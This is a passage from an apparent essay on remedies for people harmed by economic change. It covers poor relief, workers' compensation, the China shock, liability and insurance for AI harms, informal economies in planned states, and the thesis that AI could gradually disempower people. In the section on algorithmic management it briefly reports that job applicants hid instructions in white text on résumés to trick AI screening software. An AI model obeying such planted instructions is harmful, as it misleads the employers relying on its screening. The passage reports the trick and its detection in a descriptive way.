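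Greif and Iyigun (2013), in *What Did the Old Poor Law Really Accomplish?*, tested whether poor relief also reduced unrest. They compared relief in 39 English counties at six dates between 1685 and 1815 with the number of food riots that followed. An increase of one standard deviation in a county's relief per head, a typical difference between counties, was associated with about 50 percent fewer food riots. In an earlier paper, *Social Institutions, Violence, and Innovations* (2012), they argued that relief helped Britain industrialise because people with something to fall back on were less likely to react violently to new methods.

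The evidence is weaker than the headline number. When the two economists allowed for changes that affected the whole country at once, the effect over the full period was no longer statistically significant. It became barely significant again once they left out the years after 1815, when counties with more relief had more riots. Protests over land and enclosure were also more common where relief was generous. Magistrates may have paid more relief where they expected trouble, which would make it look less effective than it was.

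Fewer riots also benefit the people who own the mills and barns. The poor did gain something, since relief in 1803 came to about 9 percent of the income of the poorer half of households and cost 1.7 percent of national output. But taxpayers came to think relief encouraged idleness and large families, and in 1834, when real wages had barely begun to rise, Parliament made it harder to get. The share of people receiving it fell from 11.4 percent in 1803 to 2.4 percent in 1901. Part of that fall reflects growing prosperity, but the 1834 law shows that a society can give up a remedy while many people still need it.

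### Paying injured workers without proof of fault

In 1837 a railway worker in Massachusetts left a switch in the wrong position, and a train came off the track. The engine driver, Nicholas Farwell, lost a hand and sued the railway. The state's highest court ruled against him in 1842, reasoning that he had accepted the risk of a careless colleague when he took the job and that his wages already paid him for it.

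For most of the next seventy years, an injured American worker could win compensation only by showing that his employer had been careless. Even then, as the economist Price Fishback explains, the employer could avoid liability by proving that the worker had known of the danger, that a fellow worker had caused the accident, or that the worker had been careless himself. Employers settled most cases out of court. About half the families of workers killed on the job received nothing, and the rest received about a year's income on average.

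Most states replaced this system between 1911 and 1920. Under the new laws, known as workers' compensation, a worker hurt on the job reports the injury and, after a waiting period of several days, receives medical care and up to two thirds of his wage, regardless of who was at fault. In return, he gives up the right to sue his employer. The employer must either buy insurance, privately or from a state fund, or show that it can pay claims itself.

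Kantor and Fishback, in *How Minnesota Adopted Workers' Compensation*, calculate that a death benefit in Pennsylvania under workers' compensation was worth about 2.4 years of an average factory wage. By comparison, a family with an even chance of receiving one year's income under the old rules would receive half a year's income on average.

Fishback and Kantor's *Did Workers Pay for the Passage of Workers' Compensation Laws?* (1995) shows that employers recovered a significant part of the cost of workers' compensation by paying lower wages. According to a review from the Independent Institute, a free-market think tank, wages fell by about 2.2 percent in coal mining and 1.6 percent in lumber, roughly what the benefits cost, but by only 0.3 percent in the heavily unionised building trades. Non-union miners were probably still better off, because they could not easily have bought the same protection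 themselves. Insurers had been reluctant to sell accident policies to individuals, since they could not tell careful workers from careless ones. This mattered much less when an employer insured a whole workforce.

The laws passed because employers wanted them too. By 1910 courts and legislatures were weakening employers' legal defences, and liability premiums were rising. Minnesota's labour bureau called for payment regardless of fault in 1892, but the state passed a law only in 1913, after employers, unions and the state bar association had begun to work together. They still fought over the details, and Minnesota's first benefits ranked nineteenth among the 22 states that had such laws.

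The first lasting state compensation laws came 69 years after the Farwell ruling, and the last, in Mississippi in 1948, came 106 years after it. Germany had already introduced accident insurance in 1884, and Britain had passed a compensation law in 1897.

Insurance also gives employers a reason to prevent accidents if their premiums depend on their claims. Suppose a sawmill's accidents cost its insurer $2,000 a year, and a $300 guard on the saw would prevent $600 of that. If the insurer passes on the saving, the guard pays for itself in six months. The evidence that this happened is mixed. In the Social History Portal's review *Origins of Workers' Compensation*, the historian Mark Aldrich finds compelling evidence that railways cut accidents in response to tougher liability laws. Railways made surprise checks on train crews and installed better signals, and deaths among trainmen fell sharply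 from about 1907. But most railway workers stayed under the fault system, with employers' old defences removed, so this shows the effect of making employers pay rather than of dropping the question of fault. Coal mines had no such improvement in the 1920s. The economists Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated that, in recent decades, American job deaths would have been at least a fifth higher without workers' compensation.

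The schemes worked best for visible injuries such as a severed finger, which had an obvious date and place. Lung disease in miners was harder to cover because it developed over decades and had several possible causes. By 1939 only 23 states covered any occupational diseases, and coal miners with black lung had no federal programme until 1969. At first, many of the poorest workers, including farm labourers and domestic servants, had no cover.

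### Chinese imports and American towns

During the twentieth century governments extended the same idea to unemployment, sickness and old age. Rodrik (1998), in *Why Do More Open Economies Have Bigger Governments?*, found that countries that trade more tend to have larger governments, especially where export and import prices are volatile. He suggests that public spending insures people against shocks from abroad. The same year, the economists Alberto Alesina and Romain Wacziarg offered a simpler explanation, that small countries have to trade more and also have fewer people to share the fixed costs of a state. *On the Relationship between Trade Openness and Government Size* (2019) finds that the link depends on export prices being volatile and the country being democratic, which fits Rodrik's idea that people demand insurance and governments sometimes supply it. But a large public budget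 doesn't show that the money reaches the people trade has hurt.

After China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, American factories making furniture, textiles and electronics faced a surge of cheap imports. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared commuting zones, groups of counties within which people travel to work. A zone full of furniture factories faced far more Chinese competition than one that made aircraft. Imports could also have changed because American demand did, so they used China's exports to other rich countries to isolate the part of the change that was due to China. The method measures how much worse the more exposed zones did than the others, not the effect on the country as a whole.

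*On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) followed the zones to 2019. Import competition had lowered the share of working-age people with manufacturing jobs by 1.54 percentage points, over half of the total decline. About 86 percent of that loss showed up as lower overall employment, because most of the people affected did not find other work. The import surge had levelled off around 2010, but the damage remained in 2019. A summary of the study, SCCEI's *The China Shock and Its Enduring Effects*, reports that 6.3 percent of Americans had lower real incomes even after counting the benefit of cheaper imports.

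Government payments offset very little of the loss. Autor and colleagues found that most of the extra money came through Social Security and Medicare, the programmes for retired and disabled people, which workers generally receive by leaving work for good. Aid for poor households barely increased. In the economists' original 2013 study, each additional $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker raised government payments by about $58 per resident. Only 23 cents of that came from Trade Adjustment Assistance, the programme Congress had created in 1962 for workers displaced by imports.

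Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2025) report in *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* that by 2013 new jobs outside manufacturing had fully replaced the factory jobs lost in places exposed to Chinese imports, and that employment then grew faster there than elsewhere. But using tax and census records to follow individual workers, they found that few of the original factory workers had moved into the new jobs. These went mostly to young people, women, immigrants and US-born Hispanics, and about two thirds of the growth was in the lowest-paid third of jobs. Most of the older workers stayed in manufacturing until they retired, with smaller pay rises than they would otherwise have had. They also became less likely to move away.

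The full study, *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), describes this as a recovery in jobs alongside rising joblessness. Both can happen in a town that starts with 10,000 adults and 6,000 jobs, so that 60 percent of adults work. Factories cut 1,000 jobs, and over fifteen years shops and clinics add 1,300, bringing the total to 6,300. But the adult population has grown to 11,500, so only about 55 percent of adults work. Employment could be at a record high while most of the people who lost their jobs were still worse off. The same could be true of many older stories of adaptation, which historians usually tell about places because they rarely have records that follow the same people for twenty years.

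According to a critique from AEI, an American think tank, correcting various problems in the original analysis tends to shrink the estimated effect by more than half. A smaller effect would mean that fewer people were harmed, but it would not explain why so little help reached them.

The political reaction looks much like Polanyi's double movement. Autor and colleagues report that voters in exposed regions turned to right-wing Republicans, often in place of moderate Democrats. The tariffs of 2018 and 2019 raised prices without bringing back factory jobs, but the places they were meant to protect became more supportive of President Trump. The delay has lasted 25 years, counting from 2001.

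Better aid might have helped. Officials assigned applications for Trade Adjustment Assistance to investigators more or less at random, and some investigators approved more than others. The economist Benjamin Hyman used this to compare similar workers who did and did not get in. Those who got in, and could retrain, earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years. Hyman and two colleagues later studied the programme's wage top-up for workers over 50 who took lower-paid jobs. Those just old enough to qualify returned to work sooner and earned more in the long run than those just too young. Congress let Trade Adjustment Assistance close to new applicants in July 2022.

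### Compensation for harm from AI

Someone harmed by an AI system today may be in much the same position as Nicholas Farwell. If an AI agent deletes a small firm's customer records, the company that sold the agent can say that the firm accepted the risk in the terms of use, that the firm gave careless instructions, or that another company's model made the mistake. These arguments closely resemble the three old defences, and the firm faces the further difficulty that nobody may be able to explain why the model deleted the records.

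European governments have eased part of this burden. A directive agreed in 2024 treats software, including AI, as a product, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to apply it. A person who suffers injury or property damage must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. If the technology makes the defect or its role in the harm excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume it. The directive does not cover purely financial losses or discrimination, so it would not help a worker replaced by a model or an applicant wrongly rejected by one. In 2025 the European Commission abandoned a second proposal, which would have helped people sue over carelessness involving AI.

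The American legal scholar Gabriel Weil goes further. In a 2024 paper he proposed making developers of advanced AI pay for certain harms regardless of fault. He would also add damages when a small accident reveals the risk of a much larger one, since nobody could collect compensation after a true catastrophe. Suppose an incident does $10 million of damage, and there was one chance in a thousand that it would have done $100 billion. The developer would pay

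$10 million + 0.001 × $100 billion = $110 million.

This gives developers a reason to care about disasters they could never pay for. But a court would have to estimate the one-in-a-thousand chance, and METR's reviewers could not do that confidently even with access to Anthropic's internal evidence.

A fund that pays people harmed by AI without a lawsuit would be closer to workers' compensation. The United States has had such a fund for vaccine injuries since 1988, financed by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease a vaccine prevents. Officials maintain a table that lists injuries and how soon after vaccination each must appear, and people whose injuries match it are usually paid. A similar table for AI could cover harms that are easy to recognise, such as theft through a cloned voice or a payment that an agent made without permission. It would not cover harms that develop slowly and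 are spread across many people, just as the first accident laws did not cover black lung.

### What insurers need

All of these schemes need someone to price the risk. Accident insurers could do that because sawmill accidents happen at a fairly steady rate and an accident in one mill does not cause accidents in others. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1 percent chance a year of a $100,000 loss. It expects about 100 claims a year, worth $10 million, and will almost never see more than 130, which it can cover if each firm pays $1,300.

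Now suppose that all 10,000 firms use the same AI model, and the whole risk comes from a fault that would hit all of them at once. Each firm still has a 1 percent chance of a $100,000 loss. The insurer still pays $10 million a year on average, but it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. Its premiums of $13 million a year would take 77 years to cover that one loss. Using different models may not help much, since they often make the same mistakes.

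Insurers seem to see AI this way. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard American insurance policies, introduced clauses that let insurers exclude claims arising from generative AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators to let them exclude AI from some policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. A broker at Aon told the newspaper that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a failure that caused 10,000 losses at once.

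Other insurers are starting to cover AI failures. In 2025 the Canadian firm Armilla began selling policies, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, that pay out when an AI tool performs much worse than it did in Armilla's initial test. Such policies probably push customers to prevent failures, as factory insurance did at its best, because a customer whose tool fails the test has to fix it or pay more. But insurers have little loss data to set prices with. News reports of AI failures leave out how many times the same system worked, and last year's figures may be for a model that is no longer sold.

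Insurers have dealt with shared disasters before, usually with a state behind them. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers began to exclude terrorism, and Congress agreed in 2002 to bear part of the losses. American nuclear plants each carry $500 million of private cover, and if an accident costs more, all the plants' owners share the bill, up to a total of about $16 billion. In Japan, such cover proved far too small after the 2011 Fukushima accident. The plant's owner had ¥120 billion of cover and has since had to pay more than ¥10 trillion in compensation, which it could do only with government help. An AI pool on the American nuclear model could pay for a bad year of fraud or data loss. If a catastrophe cost more than the AI companies and the treasury together could afford, some of the losses would go uncompensated.

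### Income for people whom AI displaces

Lost work is a different problem because it may happen without an accident or wrongdoing. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested in 2025 that the government could take perhaps 3 percent of AI companies' revenue from each use of a model and redistribute it. On $100 billion of revenue, that would raise $3 billion, or about $9 for each American. The tax could pay to retrain some displaced workers, but it could not replace many wages unless AI revenue or the tax rate were far higher.

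Governments would also have to decide who qualifies. Applicants to a scheme for people who lost their jobs to AI would have to prove that AI was the cause, and a firm that dismisses clerks during a slump may not itself know how many it would have kept without the software. Applicants to Trade Adjustment Assistance had the same difficulty proving that imports were responsible. Paying everybody would avoid the question, just as the accident laws avoided the question of fault, but it would cost far more. Paying $1,000 a month to a million displaced workers would cost $12 billion a year, while paying it to every American adult would cost about $3.2 trillion, close to half of federal spending.

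Altman helped to finance a trial of such payments. From 2020, a research group gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, and a comparison group $50 a month. The people who received more worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week, partly because some stopped working. This effect is modest and may not matter much for people with few jobs to return to. But the trial took place while the rest of the economy still needed workers and generated tax revenue, so it cannot show how a country would finance the payments if AI greatly reduced the number of people earning wages.

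## Informal trade and rule-breaking in planned economies

Unemployment pay, deposit guarantees and appeals all depend on the authorities to act. In a planned economy, the state ran the system that did the harm, and ordinary people could seldom make it change its policies. Soviet citizens had no independent tribunal, open protest could mean prison, and few could emigrate. They could still grow and trade food outside the official system, and break rules when officials didn't notice or had a reason to ignore the violation.

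Planners in Moscow decided how much steel, cloth and milk each enterprise should produce, who should receive it and at what price. A woman who found no milk in her state shop couldn't tell whether a farm had missed its target, a ministry had misjudged demand or the manager had sold the milk illegally. The reason mattered much less to her if she owned a cow, because she could get milk without the shop.

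### Private plots

Stalin's government began seizing peasants' land, livestock and grain stores in 1929, and up to 6.5 million people died in the famine of 1932–33. Officials tolerated small household plots from 1930, and in 1935 a model charter confirmed the right of collective-farm families to keep them. The charter came six years after the seizures began, a far shorter delay than for most remedies, but it came after the famine.

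Makeenko (1966), in *Economic Role of Personal Subsidiary Husbandry*, an article for a Soviet economics journal, reported that private plots covered about 3 percent of the country's cultivated land and produced about 17 percent of its farm output. They supplied 60 percent of the potatoes, over 40 percent of the meat and almost 68 percent of the eggs. By the 1980s they produced more than a quarter of all farm output, according to Country Studies' *Agriculture*, a US Library of Congress guide. Using the 1966 figures, a hectare of private plot produced

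(17 ÷ 3) ÷ (83 ÷ 97) ≈ 6.6

times as much as a hectare of state or collective land. This flatters the plots, because families grew little grain on them and fed their animals partly on fodder from the collective farm.

Makeenko argued that the planned economy needed household plots. Collective farmers earned about half as much as industrial workers, and a typical farm family in Russia got about 90 percent of its potatoes and nearly all its milk, meat and eggs from its own plot. If the collective farms had been responsible for feeding their members properly, they would have had less to deliver to the state.

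Between 1958 and 1964 the government restricted private farming by reducing the size of plots and the fodder that farmers could earn for their animals. Sales at farm markets in towns fell by a third and prices rose by 27 percent. The harvest of 1963 was very poor, so the restrictions probably caused only part of the price rise. After the government lifted them, private cattle herds grew by 2.8 million in a single year, and by the summer of 1966 market prices were 6 percent lower than in 1964.

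### Favours and pushers

People also bought, sold and stole a great deal outside the plan. Kim (2003), in *Informal economy activities of Soviet households*, used unpublished family budget surveys to estimate that 23 percent of household spending between 1969 and 1990 was informal, including the value of food that families grew and ate themselves. Counting this activity would add 6.8 percent to the Soviet Union's national product. For Russia alone, Shida (2017), in *Russia's Informal Economic Growth*, estimates that informal activity averaged 12.6 percent of output between 1960 and 1990, and thinks this is too low. The surveyors found families through their workplaces, and colleagues and party members helped with the survey, so families had good reason not to report illegal purchases such as stolen petrol.

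Money alone often couldn't buy what people wanted, so they used *blat*. Ledeneva (2003), in *Informal Practices in Changing Societies*, defines it as the use of personal contacts to get scarce goods and find a way round formal procedures. A shop assistant might put aside a good piece of beef for a doctor, who would later get the assistant's mother an early appointment with a specialist. Ledeneva calls these exchanges "favours of access", because people gave each other access to public property rather than things they owned. A Soviet joke listed the paradoxes of socialism, among them that the shops were empty but the fridges were full.

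Factory managers also got supplies informally. If a tractor plant's ball bearings did not arrive, its manager could miss his target or send out a *tolkach*, or "pusher", to get some by charm, barter or bribery. Managers raised money for this by overcharging customers and selling goods on the side. *Plans, Prices, and Corruption* (Harrison and Kim, 2006) describes many of these managers as "corrupt yet loyal", since they broke the law to meet the plan. Tight targets gave managers a reason to spend illicit money on the factory instead of on themselves. Harrison and Kim suggest that when planners eased the targets in the mid-1970s, managers began to keep more of the money. Corruption then grew only modestly, but it contributed less to output.

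### Time, false figures and fear

It took time for people to find everything themselves. In the early 1980s the average Muscovite spent the equivalent of a month's work each year in queues, according to a Soviet newspaper cited in the Christian Science Monitor's *Waiting, Waiting*. People without useful contacts, such as a pensioner who had nothing a butcher wanted, queued longer and got less.

Workarounds also corrupted the information that planners relied on. Time magazine described Moscow taxi drivers who jacked up their cars and left the wheels spinning for hours to claim for miles they had not driven. Factories exaggerated on a larger scale, passing off small changes as better products and charging more for them. Official figures showed machinery output growing by 11.2 percent a year between 1951 and 1987, while the CIA estimate that Harrison and Kim use put growth at 5.6 percent. Planners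 who believed the official figure would have overestimated how much machinery was available.

Managers also had to fear the party's control commissions, which looked for falsified reports and illegal trading. Belova, who has studied the commissions, writes that managers aimed to fulfil the plan even if that meant breaking the law. From 1961 courts could impose the death penalty for large-scale theft of state property. Almost everyone had broken some law, so an official who wanted to punish a particular person could usually find legal grounds.

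Economists disagree about whether informal trade and rule-breaking helped sustain the Soviet system or weakened it. Kim found that the informal share of spending did not grow between 1969 and 1990, so he doubts that informal trade explains the Soviet collapse. But Kim and Shida (2014), in *Shortages and the Informal Economy in the Soviet Republics*, compared the 15 republics from 1965 to 1989 and concluded that shortages and informal trade made each other worse. Shortages drove people to informal sellers, who took some of their goods and materials from the official economy, which left less in the shops. Both findings could hold if informal trade stayed roughly the same size but planners became less able to replace the goods and materials it took.

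### Scott's argument

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the Yale political scientist James Scott argued more generally that formal schemes depend on practical knowledge their planners do not recognise. Officials can manage only what they can record, so they reduce a forest to a volume of timber and a village to a list of households with a quota. Their plans leave out most of what the people there know and do, such as which field floods in April. Scott called this practical knowledge *mētis*, a Greek word for cunning. His simplest evidence is the work-to-rule strike, in which employees follow every regulation exactly and production slows drastically. Soviet collective farms were one of his main cases. If he is right, a state that enforced all its rules would badly damage its own economy, and officials would get little warning from their statistics, which leave out the practices that had kept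 the economy going.

In his review of *Seeing Like a State*, DeLong complained that Scott had repeated Hayek's case against central planning but refused to admit it. Scott distanced himself from Hayek because he thought large companies and markets also leave out what doesn't fit their categories. Scott and the economists agree about planned economies, so their dispute matters little here.

Another objection is that Scott chose disasters as his examples. Vaccination campaigns and city sewers also imposed a standard scheme without consulting local people, and they saved many lives. Scott partly allowed for this by blaming the worst disasters on a combination of sweeping ambition, an authoritarian state and a society too weak to resist. Critics add that informal practice can be unjust, as it was to the pensioner without contacts, and can prolong a bad system.

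Cases chosen because they were disasters cannot show how much informal practice usually matters. A better test would keep the plan but remove the workarounds, as the Chinese government came close to doing at the end of the 1950s.

### China without workarounds

Between 16.5 million and 45 million people died in China's famine of 1959–61. Inflated harvest reports contributed to it, but *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) identifies a further cause in how the state collected grain. Officials set each region's quota in advance, using harvests at least two years old because checking a harvest often took more than a year. In autumn the collective farms had to hand over the fixed amount, even if too little remained for the farmers. The state kept quotas rigid because local leaders had reasons to report too much or too little, and ignoring their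 latest reports gave them less to gain by lying.

Meng and colleagues illustrate the result with two farming regions and a city, each of which needs 100 tons of food. Harvests are normal four years in five and 20 percent lower in the fifth. The state works out the average harvest and sets quotas that would give everybody an equal share of it.

| Tons of grain | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
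| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Bad harvest | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Average harvest, which the state expects | 240 | 163 | 0 |
| Fixed quota | 106 | 29 | receives 134 |
| Food left after a normal harvest | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Food left after a bad harvest | 94 | 107 | 134 |

After a bad harvest, people starve in region A, which grows the most food. Its harvest falls by more tons than B's, but the quota stays the same. The country still has 336 tons, enough for 112 in each region, so adjusting the quotas to the harvest would have prevented the famine.

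Small workarounds would also have closed the gap in Region A. Region B had 7 tons to spare and A was short of 6, so a few traders with carts could have moved enough grain. Families in A could have stored 6 of the 44 spare tons from a normal year, or some of them could have moved to the city. But the Chinese state had banned private grain trade, private grain stores and free movement, and it sent search parties to find hidden grain. People ate in communal kitchens and had nothing to fall back on when the kitchens ran out.

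The records fit the example. Provinces that grew more food per person had higher death rates in the worst famine years, but not in ordinary years. After the 1959 harvest, the countryside as a whole kept about 2,329 calories of grain per person a day, more than the 1,871 that Meng and colleagues estimate people needed for heavy work and healthy growth. They attribute 32 to 43 percent of the deaths to the rigid quotas. That estimate depends on harvest figures they reconstructed from weather, land and population, because officials had falsified the originals. But counties with good farming conditions also had unusually few survivors from the famine years in the 1990 census, which supports the provincial pattern.

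From the summer of 1960, the Chinese government let families cook and store their own food and grow sweet potatoes on small strips of land. Officials sometimes ignored people who traded on the black market or ate unripe crops. Meng and colleagues think these practices helped people survive until the next harvest. The state also reduced its quotas and, in 1961, sent grain back to the villages, so nobody can tell how many lives the workarounds saved.

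### Markets in North Korea

North Korea's state ration system failed in the mid-1990s. The famine that followed killed between 600,000 and 1 million people, about 3 to 5 percent of the population, according to the estimate that Haggard and Noland (2010), in *Political Attitudes under Repression*, consider the most careful. People foraged, travelled without permits, bartered and then sold food for cash. Local officials and factory managers joined in. The government began to legalise some of this in 1998 and went further in 2002. Haggard and Noland (2009), in *Reform from Below*, stress that the change was unplanned, resulted from the state's failure and was partly unwelcome to the government.

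Most of what is known about these markets comes from people who left North Korea. Haggard, Noland and their researchers interviewed more than 1,600 refugees in China and South Korea, as Ramstad (2011) reports in *Marcus Noland on NK's refugees and economy*. The Acton Institute's *Witness to Transformation*, a review of the resulting book, reports that nearly half of those interviewed in South Korea had earned all their income from private business, and 69 percent had earned at least half of it that way. Of those interviewed in China, 62 percent had relied on markets as their main source of food.

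The refugees may not be typical of North Koreans. About two thirds of the 300 surveyed in South Korea in 2008 came from two northeastern provinces that have less than a quarter of the population, lie near the Chinese border and suffered badly in the famine. Only 15 percent had left after 2005, as *Opening North Korea*, another review of the book, points out. However, the little evidence from inside the country agrees with the refugees' accounts. In a survey commissioned by the Washington think tank CSIS, 26 of 36 people living in North Korea said they got almost all their household income from markets, though so small a sample gives only a rough indication.

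North Korean traders lived with the threat of arrest. The government turned against the markets again from 2005, and *Repression and Punishment in North Korea* (Haggard and Noland, 2009) found that it disproportionately punished people involved in trade. Noland told Eurasia Review that the police increasingly terrorised traders and took bribes from them. In late 2009 the government replaced the currency and limited how much old money people could exchange, which wiped out many traders' savings. Food prices soared, and officials soon let the markets reopen.

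Bribes made North Korean traders' lives miserable, but they also kept the markets open, because an officer who lived on bribes had no interest in closing a market for good. Traders had fewer ways around the rules after 2020, when the government sealed the border with China. Human Rights Watch reported in 2024, based on satellite images and interviews, that new fences and guard posts had cut off much of the informal trade on which many families depended.

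### Getting round a machine manager

Many workers now get their instructions through software. In a 2025 OECD survey of more than 6,000 managers in six countries, 90 percent of those in the United States said their firms used at least one program to instruct, monitor or evaluate staff, compared with an average of 79 percent in the four European countries. Drivers who get jobs from an app can't see how it sets fares, but they may notice patterns. In 2019, drivers waiting at an airport near Washington switched off their apps together so that the software would detect a shortage and raise fares, then switched them back on.

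Such tricks can also keep the software working. In a 2022 study of motorcycle drivers in Jakarta, Rida Qadri and Catherine D'Ignazio described how drivers used their own knowledge of the city to make up for the app's poor picture of it, which helped sustain a system they also resisted. Breaking the rules can also make work harder for workers. In 2020 the Chinese magazine *Renwu* reported that food couriers were running red lights to meet their deadlines, and that the software used their faster times to set shorter deadlines. Soviet managers faced the same problem, and hid what their factories could produce so that planners would not raise the target.

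Office workers who use AI themselves have plenty of room to evade the rules. A 2025 survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, found that 57 percent of employees hid their use of AI at work and that almost half had used it in ways that broke company policy. Job applicants have tried to trick the programs that screen them by hiding instructions in white text on their résumés. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that one large staffing firm's software was catching hidden text in about 100,000 résumés a year, so applicants still thought the trick worth trying.

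Unlike a Soviet inspector, the software can check everything. Suppose a worker bends a rule 200 times a year. An inspector who checks one action in a thousand and always recognises a violation has about an 18 percent chance of catching her within the year (1 − 0.999^200). A program that checks every action but detects only 5 percent of violations will almost certainly catch her (1 − 0.95^200 ≈ 99.996 percent). It also can't be bribed with a piece of beef. A supervisor who knows the job may still ignore the alert, unless the software can cut pay or suspend an account itself.

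Companies can close loopholes without monitoring by making their rules harder to predict. In a 2021 study, Hatim Rahman described a freelancing website that hid how it scored workers after they had learned to inflate their ratings. In 2025 Reuben Binns and colleagues at Oxford analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 British Uber drivers, who had used their legal right to their own data. After Uber began to vary pay and fares by trip in 2023, its typical share of a fare rose from 25 to 29 percent and drivers' earnings became less predictable. The study measured pay rather than evasion, but drivers who can't predict a fare have little chance of manipulating it.

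The law can protect some of the gaps. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to adopt rules that ban companies such as Uber from analysing workers' private conversations or emotional state, and from collecting data on them when they are not working. Under these rules, only a human may decide to close a worker's account. The rules do not apply to ordinary offices and warehouses, whose managers can buy much the same software.

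## Why rulers and owners made concessions

The drivers who switched off their apps at an airport near Washington could raise their own fares because the company had no rides to sell without them. They had *bargaining power*, the ability to win concessions by withholding something the other side needs, such as labour, taxes, votes or public order. Almost every remedy in the earlier sections took money or freedom of action from someone powerful. If the powerful gave way because they needed the people below them, people whom nobody needs may not get similar remedies.

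### The gradual disempowerment thesis

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) base a forecast about AI on the argument that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well because those systems could not run without them. Firms need workers, and customers with wages to spend. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at about 60 percent of national output for a century, and household spending makes up about 70 percent. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator has to avoid antagonising his army, because soldiers can refuse orders. Ideas that badly harm the communities that hold them tend to die out with those communities.

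People can also steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting. Kulveit and colleagues think these systems' dependence on people may matter more, and that people underrate it because they have never lived without it. Suppose AI can do most work more cheaply than people. Firms that keep their staff lose business to firms that replace them with AI. The government taxes AI companies instead of wages and keeps order with cameras and drones that never disobey. Elections may continue, but ministers lose little by ignoring what voters want. All of this could happen without anyone planning it or any AI system rebelling. In the mild version of the forecast, people live comfortably but have less and less say. In the severe version, they cannot afford land, energy or food, because machines use the same resources more profitably.

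Taxing the machines and paying everyone an income would not remove the problem, because people would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) argues that rich countries built welfare states to prevent revolution, and that elites who no longer needed workers would have reason to dismantle public education and other reforms. He considers this outcome unlikely but catastrophic.

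Historians can check the claim about the past, though nobody can test the forecast yet. If the claim is right, rulers and owners should have conceded most when they most needed people's work, money or obedience.

### Bread riots and the Reform Act

In 1971 the historian E. P. Thompson described how eighteenth-century English crowds responded when bread became too expensive. They often stopped wagons or opened barns, sold the grain at what they considered a fair price, and gave the owner the money. Thompson thought a riot could backfire, because farmers then kept their grain away from the market, but he also thought fear of riots restrained prices in other years and pushed the gentry to organise relief.

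French crowds did much the same in 1775, with less success. Louis XVI's finance minister, Turgot, had freed the grain trade from most controls just before a poor harvest. That spring, crowds around Paris seized grain and flour in some 300 incidents known as the Flour War. Turgot sent about 25,000 soldiers, and the authorities hanged two men in Paris. He lost office a year later, mainly because he had offended nobles and other privileged groups, and his successors brought back the controls the crowds had wanted.

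The best statistical evidence that disorder wins concessions comes from England's Great Reform Act of 1832. Before the Act, at most 3 percent of the English population could vote. In August 1830, farm labourers in Kent began breaking machines and setting fires, and the unrest, known as the Swing riots, spread across the countryside. The following March, the House of Commons passed a reform bill by 302 votes to 301. The prime minister, Earl Grey, needed a larger majority and called an election, which became in effect a referendum on reform.

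Aidt and Franck, in *Democratization under the threat of revolution*, mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within ten kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. Reformers gained more seats where more riots had occurred nearby, and the riots account for about half of their gain since the 1830 election. The riots did not predict the result in 1830, before most of them had happened, so the rioting districts had not simply favoured reform all along.

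The two economists also tried to rule out a separate cause of both the riots and the votes. The riots spread along the roads from Sevenoaks in Kent, so they used each constituency's travel time from Sevenoaks to predict how many riots it would have. This method produced estimates two to five times as large as their other ones. Saiegh (2024), in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, attributes the gap to a flaw in the method, so the smaller estimates are safer.

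Fear was one of several influences. Grey's party had favoured limited reform long before the riots, partly because it expected the new voters to support it. *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (Aidt and Franck, 2019) found that peaceful campaigning had played an important part in the one-vote majority in the Commons.

The labourers gained little. The riots frightened the men who could already vote into sharing power, but Parliament gave the vote to better-off householders and tenants, who were much more like the existing voters than the labourers were. Courts sentenced about 500 rioters to transportation to Australia and hanged 19. Most farm labourers had to wait until 1884 for the vote.

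### Why the rich gave votes instead of handouts

The rich risked higher taxes by giving the poor the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that the rich could not have bought peace with handouts instead, because poor people would not have believed the handouts would last.

Imagine a country of 100 families, where 80 poor families earn £10 a year each and 20 rich ones earn £60. Nobody can raise the tax rate above 30 percent, because people would then move their work out of the taxman's reach. If the poor have the vote, they choose 30 percent, and the state collects £600 and pays every family £6. A poor family ends up with

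10 − 3 + 6 = £13

and a rich one with £48. The poor could instead revolt and seize everything. Suppose that would destroy 52 percent of the economy, leaving £960, or £12 a year for each poor family. Revolt is better for them than the present £10, but the vote is better still.

Now suppose the rich keep power and offer the extra £3 only in years when the poor are organised enough to revolt. If that happens one year in ten, a poor family's income averages

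10 + 0.1 × 3 = £10.30,

so it should revolt while it can. The rich can prevent this only with something that outlasts the danger, and the vote does. If the poor could revolt nine years in ten, handouts would average £12.70, and the rich could keep power by paying them. Poor people who are rarely able to threaten the rich therefore win the vote, while those who are always able to may win only money.

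Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this is why Germany responded to its socialist party, the strongest of the time, with social insurance rather than by giving more people the vote. The example is awkward because German men could already vote for the national parliament, though it had limited control over the government.

The model also assumes that nobody can take the vote back. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered black voters in 1896. The state then adopted a new constitution with literacy and property tests, and by 1904 it had 1,342. Planters still depended on black workers' labour, but this did not help the workers keep the vote, because they could not safely withhold their labour and the federal government had stopped protecting their rights.

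### Mass armies and taxes on the rich

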